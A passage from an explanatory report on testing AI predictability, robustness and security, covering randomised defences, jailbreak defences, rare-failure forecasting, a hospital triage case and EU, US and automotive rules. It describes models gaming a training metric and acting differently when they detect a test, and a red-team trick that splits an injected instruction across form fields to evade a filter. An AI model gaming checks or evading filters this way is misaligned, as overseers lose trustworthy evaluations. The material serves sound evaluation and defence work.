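They also built a mixture of two neural networks, which classified 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 42 per cent for one adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack used in such tests was too weak because it targeted an average of the two networks. An alteration that fools the average can fail against both, while one aimed at either network would work whenever the system picked it. A better attack cut the accuracy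 of one mixture from 61.1 to 40.7 per cent, below the 45.7 per cent of a single network. The mixture was also less accurate under attack than the single network on all four datasets and all five network designs they tried.

The theorem concerns an ideal second classifier that training may not find, so these experiments don't refute it. But Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, found that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well. Suppose a randomised classifier always reads a certain stop sign correctly when it is unaltered, but the worst alteration lowers its probability of answering "stop" to 0.7, so the attacker succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

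A fixed classifier can use one threshold t between 0 and 1 for every image and answer "stop" whenever the probability is above t. The alteration fools it only if t is 0.7 or more, which is true of 30 per cent of the possible values. For every image, the share of thresholds that give a wrong answer equals the randomised classifier's chance of a wrong answer, so the fixed classifiers do exactly as well on average as the randomised one. At least one of them must therefore do as well or better.

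The two results differ because Pinot and colleagues' attacker incurs a penalty for each alteration. Suppose the penalty is a tenth of the value of a success. Against the randomised classifier, the attacker incurs it every time and gains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average. Against a fixed one, the attacker can check first and make the alteration only when it will work, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 on average over t. Randomness helps here because the attacker can't avoid the penalty for alterations that fail.

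With three or more classes, randomness can help even when the attacker is not penalized for altering an image. Take one photograph each of a stop sign, a give-way sign and a no-entry sign, and suppose that for each pair there is one blurred image that an attacker could make from either. A photograph is safe under a fixed classifier only if both blurred images made from it get its label. Since each pair of photographs shares a blurred image, at most one photograph can be safe, and the attacker can fool any fixed classifier on at least two of the three. A classifier that picks at random between the two plausible labels is right half the time on all three. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, conclude that randomness can be crucial with many classes.

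Another option is to let all the models vote. If five models each misclassify an altered image 20 per cent of the time, independently, a random pick fails 20 per cent of the time and a majority vote only 6 per cent. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the vote's failure rate falls exponentially as the number of models grows. But similar models rarely fail independently. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) construct a case in which averaging two models is worse than using either alone, whereas a random pick can never do worse than the worst model.

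### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use randomness to produce a guarantee. They take an ordinary classifier f, add random noise to every pixel value of an image x, and ask f for a label. They repeat this many times and answer with the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c )

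Here ε is noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the noisy copies the top label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every altered image within a distance R of x:

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The distance is measured in a straight line. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With only two classes, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

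Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and f labels at least 90 per cent of the noisy copies of a sign "stop" and the rest "give way". Then R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An attacker who moves the image by 0.2 moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by 0.2, and because the cloud is wide, the old and new clouds overlap a lot. In the worst case, the probability of "stop" falls from 0.90 to 0.68. It reaches 0.50 at a distance of 0.32, and "give way" could win only beyond that distance, however f works.

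An attacker limited to a distance of 0.32 can change one value by 82 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 values by 8 levels each. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by one level would exceed that distance. As with local robustness in general, a wrong label can also have a large radius.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image and use a cautious lower limit. The chance that the stated radius is wrong is at most 0.1 per cent for each image. In the example, about 90,300 "stop" answers would be enough to claim a p_A of 0.90. The procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. With a radius of 0.5, the classifier gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 49 per cent of the photographs, and it got 67 per cent of unaltered photographs right. With a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12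 and 44 per cent.

An answer without a radius needs only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but with that few copies the system declined to answer 12 per cent of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can attack availability by pushing an image towards a tie so that the system declines to answer.

The developer can publish the model, the noise level and the whole procedure without weakening the guarantee, so the method satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that, for random transformations in general, the average over all the draws is itself a fixed classifier. The noise works like the random sample in an opinion poll, where nobody knows who will be asked but the margin of error is known in advance. A user can therefore predict that the label will stay the same under every alteration within the radius, including attacks not yet invented.

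According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), adding enough noise to remove the small regions that attackers exploit also introduces a lot of error if the classifier is more complicated than a straight dividing line.

### Trying again

If an altered image fools a randomised classifier 5 per cent of the time, and the classifier draws new random values for each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts works is 1 − 0.95^N.

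| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

An attacker can send the same altered image to a randomised classifier repeatedly until it gives a wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Repetition does not help against a fixed classifier, because its answer to the same image never changes. If 5 per cent of altered images fool a fixed classifier on the first attempt, only the same 5 per cent will have fooled it after 20 attempts with each.

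An attack's average success rate isn't enough to calculate the risk. If the attack never works on half the images and works 10 per cent of the time on the other half, its average success rate is 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts on a randomly chosen image is 44 per cent.

Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a version that used the same noise every time. The randomised version was less robust against repeated attempts, even with the 100 noisy copies of each input that Cohen and colleagues recommend. Under an ordinary attack, the two were equally robust once they used about five copies, so the protection came from combining several answers. However, smoothing's theoretical guarantee no longer holds if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it in advance.

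Lucas and colleagues have a weaker case for a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a second model to clean it. Accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with fresh noise, 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern, and 88 per cent when the defence alternated among three fixed patterns. They take this as evidence that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, but the remaining 21 points depended on varying the noise, at least against that attack.

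Randomness also makes defences harder to evaluate. When an attack fails against a randomised defence, evaluators can't easily tell whether the model has no weakness or the noise hid one. Lucas and colleagues therefore ask developers to provide a fixed version for testing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from attacks on published defences that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it.

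The Nag Factor assumes that attempts carry no penalty and one success is enough. If each failed attempt instead has a 10 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught and permanently blocked, the attacker succeeds only 34 per cent of the time, even with no other limit on attempts.

### Defences for language models

The randomness in how language models choose their words doesn't protect them from jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. The arithmetic above applies to a jailbreak that works 5 per cent of the time.

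The smoothing guarantee doesn't carry over directly to text. A paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, so there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. SmoothLLM applies the same idea by randomly altering several copies of a request and combining the results, but it lacks the same guarantee. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports scores from 0.18 to 0.84 for SmoothLLM on eight sets of jailbreaks against one model, and from 0.92 to 0.96 for the paper's own method. Since the paper promotes a rival defence, its comparison needs independent confirmation.

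Other recent defences change the system without necessarily making it random. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) uses a rule to rewrite each request before the model receives it. The experiments cover only attackers who don't know a defence exists, and the paper claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule and adapt to it. This falls short of Kerckhoffs's standard unless the operator can treat the rule as a key and replace it faster than attackers learn it. The paper also warns that a defence which suppresses too many answers can amount to a denial of service.

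*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) keeps the model's parameters fixed but adds a memory of safety rules, which starts empty and grows as the system encounters jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works today may fail next month, but the answer to an ordinary request may also change. The results of a safety test apply only to the rules in memory when the test was run.

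### Who should find what unpredictable

A defender is best off when an attacker can predict with certainty that every attempt will fail. Unpredictability is useful when the defender can't achieve that. The attacker should then be unable to predict the key, the random draw or the timing of checks, but can be allowed to know everything else.

Users need predictable decisions. For example, two people with identical loan applications should get the same result. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) makes this point about critical decisions and proposes drawing the random numbers in advance, then taking a majority vote over the same draws every time. This makes the answers repeatable, and the paper proves that, with enough draws, they stay about as robust as those of the original randomized system. The stored draws may need the same protection as a secret key, since an attacker who has them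 can test attacks against an exact copy of the system.

Developers and evaluators should be able to predict more than users can. If the system logs the random numbers behind each answer, they can replay a failure exactly. They can also test the system with the randomness switched off, which an outside attacker can't do.

A bank can often avoid the conflict by randomising its checks and keeping its decisions fixed. Suppose its software always treats identical payments alike, and a clerk inspects a random 10 per cent of all payments. An honest customer may occasionally wait longer but gets the same decision. If a fraudster sends 20 payments, there is an 88 per cent chance that the clerk will inspect at least one. The bank could publish the 10 per cent figure, as long as nobody can tell in advance which payments the clerk will inspect.

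## How should the three properties be tested before high-stakes use?

After choosing its defences, an organisation still has to test whether the system is good enough for the job. Predictability, robustness and security need separate tests, mainly because the test cases must come from different sources. A predictability test uses ordinary cases as they arrive and scores someone's forecasts of how the system will handle them. A robustness test uses cases that the tester has changed in ways listed beforehand. A security test uses cases from someone who is trying to make the system fail.

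Predictability, robustness and security need separate tests. Accurate forecasts of a system's behavior on ordinary inputs don't show how it handles altered ones, and a tester's list of alterations leaves out those that only an attacker would think of. Attackers look for the few inputs that work, so their successes don't show how often the system fails for everyone else.

All three tests need a definition of failure. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with such a definition, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Their definition covers unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an assistant that reads a private file without permission has failed even if its answer is correct. They count a system as successful when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Since a system could then succeed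 by handing over every case, testers also have to report the share it hands over.

### Predictability: write the forecast down first

1. Decide what counts as success, who will make the forecasts, and what information they will have.
2. Collect new cases that played no part in building the system or the forecaster.
3. Record a probability of success for each case before the system runs, somewhere nobody can edit it later.
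4. Run the system, and have people who haven't seen the forecasts judge the results.
5. Compare the forecasts' Brier loss with p(1 − p), the loss of someone who knows only the success rate p.

Forecasters should have only the information they would have in real use. If a driver will rely on the forecasts, a forecaster who has read the developer's test logs will make the system look more predictable than it will be for the driver. When the forecast is the system's own confidence, which comes with its answer, it must be recorded before anyone judges the answer.

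Testers should run each case several times, because Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in AI agents, which suggests that a single run can be misleading.

The last step is to put the validity envelope into practice with a rule for declining cases. Developers should choose the rule on one set of cases and test it on another. Suppose a developer has 200 cases, including 20 errors, and tries 20 useless rules that each decline 20 cases at random. Each rule will catch two errors on average, but there is about an even chance that at least one will catch five or more. On a similar set of new cases, that rule would catch about two.

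### Robustness: one result for each change

People who know where the system will be used should list the changes to test. For a road-sign classifier, these might include fog, low sun, a scratched lens and a new camera model. The tester sets the lowest acceptable performance for each change before seeing any results, and reports each result separately, because an average could hide very poor performance in fog if the other scores are good.

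Testing the same cases with and without the change makes small drops easier to detect. If a system gets 90 per cent of 500 clear images right and 88 per cent of 500 different images in fog, the margin of error on each figure is nearly three points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the tester adds fog to the same 500 images, and ten correct answers become wrong while no wrong answer becomes right, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a system's answers vary from run to run, some will change in both directions even without the fog, and repeated runs show how many.

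*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Meyers, 2025), concludes that common robustness metrics do not reliably predict performance against a general attacker. Many published robustness scores come from attacks on a model, so they can be mistaken for security tests. The thesis's main evidence is a 2023 study in which Meyers and two colleagues tried eight attacks against eight kinds of defence on small images of digits and objects, with various settings for each. No defence improved the results against every attack, and they report that every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images. One of the three most effective attacks needed only the model's final labels, so keeping the parameters secret would not have stopped it.

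The study used only 100 images per attack, and its results leave out adversarial training, which produced the more robust image classifiers described earlier. Meyers also measures failures per second of computing time, a rate that rises on a faster computer even if the model makes the same errors. The study treats failure under attack as an upper limit on failure in the real world, but a better attack could always do more damage. Its main result doesn't depend on these choices, because a defence that helps against one attack but not another will score well or badly depending on which one the tester runs.

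### Security: a threat model and people who try to break in

A security test starts from a threat model. Evtimov and colleagues think this model should weigh what attackers could gain against what an attack would require of them. A threat model for a car's camera would include people who can stand beside the road but not people who can edit the image file, unless the car sends images over a network.

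A fixed benchmark measures security only against an attacker whose abilities never change. Evtimov and colleagues point out that attackers who knew how high-scoring defences worked have repeatedly defeated them. Attackers can also use inputs that the designers never imagined. Evtimov and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers projected false images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, and made a self-driving vehicle stop or leave its lane.

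Testers should therefore know the defence and design their attacks for it. They should also attack the whole system, including the sensors, the network, the code that combines several models, and the staff who can override it. After developers fix a weakness, testers need to look for new attacks as well as repeat the old ones, because a fix may stop only the known attack, as happened with KataGo.

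Security testing produces a list of successful attacks and the time, money, access and skill each one took. Meyers reports that an attacker can spend a few pennies to compromise a model that took several dollars to train. If the testers find no attack, they can report only how much effort they put in. A certified radius covers attacks that nobody has tried, but only those that change the input by no more than that distance.

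### What 3,000 successes in a row prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses would pass all 3,000 trials just under 5 per cent of the time. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

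A failure rate bound of 0.1 per cent allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Meyers estimates that even the weakest safety-critical regulations would require millions of test samples, and that life-and-death uses would require many billions, too many to run after every software change.

The trials must also be independent. If a hospital tests 300 patients' records in ten wordings each, and the ten versions of each record always succeed or fail together, it has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 per cent.

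The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If 60 of the 3,000 patients were infants, the bound for infants alone is 4.9 per cent.

Random tests can miss failures that an attacker could exploit, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one message in a million makes an email assistant leak its user's data. A random test of 3,000 messages has a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a message, but an attacker can search for one and send it repeatedly. The assistant would then fail on all of the attacker's messages, even though its failure rate on ordinary messages would still be one in a million.

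### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company may test a language model on a few thousand prompts, then deploy it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in the test. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

Their method relies on the fact that the same prompt can produce different answers. A prompt that got a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one in 2 per cent of attempts. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate p by collecting many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

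The forecast depends on the riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top of this plot will often be close to a straight line, so they fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

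A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Its chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures, but the line predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will produce a dangerous answer more than a third of the time.

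In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write prompts asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

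The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72 per cent describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Small risks can also add up across many prompts, even when no single prompt is bad. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.003 per cent chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95 per cent.

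The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. They think it would extend to billions of prompts, but nobody can check that in advance.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They note that two further assumptions can fail, because the plot may curve beyond the test data and a small test may contain none of the riskiest kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, a strong type of attack made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment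 of 891 usually contained at least one.

If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecast based only on common prompts can be accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model through training so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each cut it by a factor of less than 6. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks.

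Other researchers estimate how often rare failures occur by making them more common in tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collects its harmful answers, and corrects for how much less likely the original model is to give them. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely from the original, the original model's rate is 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000. This method, called importance sampling, estimates the risk without waiting for the original model to fail. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

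Running a model on realistic prompts and counting its failures may still give imprecise estimates for rare failures. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of deployment also loses precision once a behaviour is rare enough.

### How a good result can mislead

Developers can improve a score without improving the system. In Meyers' study, the defence with the best accuracy ignored every image on which the model's confidence was low, and the accuracy calculation left those images out. Counting them as missed objects gave the defended model a higher failure rate than the undefended one.

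Schwarzer and Niekum saw something similar when they trained a model only to make its worst failures easier to forecast, with no safeguard against it becoming riskier. The model became more predictable by becoming worse. The squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Their risk score covered only the first word or part-word of each answer, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the answer. To check for this, they collected 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 answers, and 170 of those leaks came only after the first word or part-word. The trained version, which had the safeguard, never leaked it. They recommend checking a trained model with measurements that were not used in its training.

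A system may also behave differently during a test than in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model can behave differently in tests without being programmed to, because its answer depends on the whole input, including any signs that a case is artificial. An invented patient with a tidy list of symptoms might get a more careful answer than a real one with half-finished notes. Testers can reduce the problem by using real cases and running the system silently alongside the people who do the work now. Once the system is in use, they should keep comparing its failure rate with the rate in the test.

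Updates make earlier test results out of date. Pan and colleagues say that whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the operator should document the change and retest the parts it affects. An operator who rents a model over the internet therefore needs a contract that bars the supplier from replacing it without notice. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases gives a quick check after each update, but developers who keep tuning the system against those cases will eventually overfit it to them, so the operator also needs new cases.

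Monitoring can catch unannounced changes. If the error rate predicted from testing is 2 per cent, 500 cases should produce about 10 errors, and 20 or more would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use, which could give a warning before the first failure.

### Testing a hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital that sees 60,000 emergency patients a year is considering a language model to sort them into "see now" and "can wait". Each patient types a description of the problem on a tablet, and a nurse adds notes and measurements such as pulse and temperature. The most dangerous error, a "miss", is rating an urgent patient "can wait".

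The hospital first runs the model silently for about five weeks, on 6,000 patients, while nurses sort them as usual. A panel of doctors later decides the correct rating for each patient. An assessor model trained on older cases also records a forecast before each run.

The model rates 94 per cent of patients correctly. Forecasting a 94 per cent chance of a correct rating for every patient gives a baseline Brier loss of 0.0564. The model's own stated confidence does worse, at 0.061, and the assessor does modestly better, at 0.0484. This modest gain is useful because the assessor identifies the patients whom the model is most likely to rate wrongly. It gives 5,000 patients a 98 per cent chance of a correct rating and the other 1,000, who are children under two or have a missing measurement, a 74 per cent chance. Both forecasts prove accurate. Sending the second group, one patient in six, to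 a nurse removes 260 of the model's 360 errors.

There were no misses among the 5,000 accepted patients, which puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.06 per cent. The hospital would accept about 50,000 patients a year under this rule, so this result is consistent with up to 30 misses a year. Only 500 of the 5,000 patients were urgent, so the model could be missing up to 0.6 per cent of urgent patients.

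The hospital can predict the model's behavior well for patients over two with complete measurements, and should not use it for anyone else.

For the robustness test, the hospital changes the records of those 500 urgent patients. Before starting, it sets a limit of two misses for each change.

| Change | Misses out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes and abbreviations | 0 |
| A different nurse rewords the notes | 1 |
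| Temperature in Fahrenheit | 0 |
| Software translates the patient's account from another language | 19 |
| The pulse monitor sticks and repeats the previous patient's reading | 14 |

The model is robust to different wording and units, but it fails on translated accounts and on readings from a stuck monitor. The hospital can decline translated accounts and add an alarm for repeated readings. The silent run would probably not have revealed the monitor problem, because no monitor stuck in those five weeks.

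The threat model for the security test includes patients who want to be seen sooner and outsiders who want to disrupt the hospital. The testers know that a filter removes text that looks like an instruction, so they split an instruction between two boxes on the tablet's form. The system then rates a healthy volunteer "see now" in 38 of 40 attempts. The testers also find that the form's web address accepts entries from anywhere without checking who sent them. An outsider could flood the queue with invented emergencies or replace a real patient's account with a milder one.

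The system fails on security because anyone with a phone could delay treatment for people who need it. A more accurate model would not fix the flaw in the form.

The hospital decides not to let the model sort patients, but it will consider a more limited use. The nurse would rate every patient first, and the model would no longer receive the patient's typed account. The model's only role would be to raise an alert when it rates a patient "see now" and the nurse has chosen "can wait". Its errors could then no longer overrule the nurse and send an urgent patient to the back of the queue. If the model were as accurate as before, there would be about three false alerts a day. But this is a different system, so the hospital would have to run all three tests again.

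The new tests also have to include the nurses. Taddeo and colleagues, writing about national security, recommend assessing teams of people and machines instead of AI systems alone. A nurse who gets used to alerts might take the absence of one as proof that a patient can wait, and check less closely. The hospital could use the alerts on randomly chosen shifts and compare how many patients nurses miss with and without them. If they missed more with the alerts, the model would be making the team worse, however accurate it was alone.

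None of these tests can bring the estimated risk to zero, so the hospital needs a way to decide when it has done enough. Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting the principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practical". In British safety practice, this usually means reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An alarm for a stuck monitor is cheap and prevents a known cause of misses, so the hospital should install it. Having a second nurse rate every patient might also prevent some misses, but it could take staff away from treating people. Taddeo and colleagues add that the acceptable risk should fall as the impact of a decision rises, and that their framework would not be enough by itself to identify and reduce the risks.

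The principle is harder to apply to attacks, because the hospital can't estimate how many people would try to disrupt its queue. It can still close the web address to outsiders, which would cost very little however many people might try.

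## What do laws and standards require?

The hospital in the last section chose its own tests and limits, but in the European Union the AI Act will determine some of them, because it lists emergency patient triage as a "high-risk" use. The Act requires robustness and security in separate paragraphs and deals with predictability only indirectly. American guidance and the standards for cars and aircraft treat the three properties in a broadly similar way. Autonomous weapons are the exception, because governments have discussed banning some of them on the ground that nobody can predict their effects.

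### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to AI used for certain listed purposes, such as triage, hiring and credit scoring, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects" for as long as they are in use.

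The robustness rules require a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans count as ways to achieve this. Developers of a system that keeps learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

On cybersecurity, the system must resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article lists several attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

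Article 15 does not mention predictability. Its closest term is "consistently", which most naturally refers to the level of performance rather than to individual answers. A triage model that rated 94 per cent of patients correctly every month could meet that requirement even if it gave the same patient different ratings on different runs.

Other articles give users some help with forecasting. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations and notice unexpected performance.

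The supplier of the hospital's triage model would therefore have to warn nurses that the model misses urgent patients when software has translated their accounts. The warning would give nurses a rough idea of when the model is reliable. However, none of these articles expressly requires anyone to measure how well nurses can predict the model's mistakes, or how well the model's confidence predicts them.

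These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed the delay in 2025 partly because the technical standards that would give "appropriate level" a practical meaning were late. It had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but not predictability. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the matching duty.

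### Accident or attack?

Article 15 separates robustness from cybersecurity mainly by the cause of an error, which a system's developers often can't see. For example, a road-sign classifier might misread a sign because of a sticker. The error looks like a robustness problem if a child put the sticker there for fun and a cybersecurity problem if a vandal meant to fool cars, but the image and the remedy are the same in both cases.

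The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also ambiguous. A patient who types an instruction to the triage model into the hospital's form may use the form but not steer the model, so a court could reasonably treat the instruction as unauthorised. The hospital's own staff might be harder to describe as third parties.

Whether altered inputs are classified as a robustness or a cybersecurity problem matters because the legal duties differ. Systems must be as robust "as possible", while cybersecurity measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A cybersecurity certificate under an EU scheme can create a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the robustness part. Providers can reduce the legal uncertainty by testing the same altered inputs against both duties.

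The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not separately require these models to be robust, but a company that builds a high-risk system on one of them must make that system robust.

### Who pays when nobody foresaw the failure

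The Act's requirements apply before harm occurs, while liability law decides who pays for it afterwards. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* compares three routes to compensation in Europe:

- Under fault-based liability, victims normally have to prove that someone caused the damage intentionally or through carelessness.
- Under strict liability, whoever uses a dangerous thing for their own purposes bears the loss, and victims only have to show that the danger materialised.
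- Under product liability, victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

Unpredictability makes the first and third routes harder. A developer can argue that no careful person would have foreseen the error, and a victim may be unable to show what in the training data led to it. The paper works through cases of cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, and argues that the difficulty remains even when the defendant hands over the documentation, training data and logs. It recommends lightening the victim's burden of proof.

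A newer EU directive on product liability covers software in products sold from December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The directive can make a company pay for some failures that nobody could explain, although it doesn't require systems to be predictable.

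### The American framework

The main American guidance is voluntary. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

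NIST treats robustness as part of "valid and reliable" and defines it as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", whereas the ISO/IEC 22989 definition has "any" circumstances. NIST groups resilience, the ability to recover from an unexpected adverse event, with security. A triage system's ability to restart properly after a power cut would count towards "secure and resilient" in NIST's scheme but towards robustness under the EU Act. A company that sells in both markets can't simply copy its results from one set of headings to the other.

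Predictability isn't one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In its nearest guidance, NIST asks organisations to document a system's "knowledge limits" and to show that it can fail safely beyond them. An organisation that does this well will have described a validity envelope, but NIST doesn't ask for a score showing whether users can tell when a case falls outside it.

In 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile covers twelve risks and includes prompt injection under information security. In its 2025 *AI Action Plan*, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Neither document adds predictability to it.

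### Cars and aircraft

Most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules. The car industry divides the subject among three international standards, according to the cause of the hazard. Suppose a car drives past a stop sign:

| Cause | Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A broken cable cuts off the camera | ISO 26262, on functional safety | Hazards from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction |
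| Low sun dazzles the camera, though every part works as designed | ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality | Hazards from the limits of a design, and from misuse that engineers can reasonably foresee |
| Someone sends the car a false message over its network | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering | Threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems |

Machine learning errors in road vehicles mostly fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. A classifier that misreads a faded sign hasn't broken down, so a process that looks only for malfunctions, the subject of ISO 26262, would miss the problem. ISO/PAS 8800 later extended the approach of both standards to AI components.

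A sticker that a vandal puts on a road sign fits awkwardly into these standards. ISO 26262 doesn't apply because the car's parts all work, and ISO 21448 leaves deliberate interference to other standards. The threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 can include the sticker, but only if the engineers think of the road sign as a way into the car's systems. The people who know why the sign classifier fails may work in a different team from those who list the threats, so it would be sensible for them to test the sticker together.

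ISO 21448 comes closest of the three to testing predictability. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers try to make the known hazardous situations safe, and they search for unknown ones through driving and simulation until they have good reason to think few remain. This measures how well the developers can foresee hazards, so drivers have to learn about them through warnings and training.

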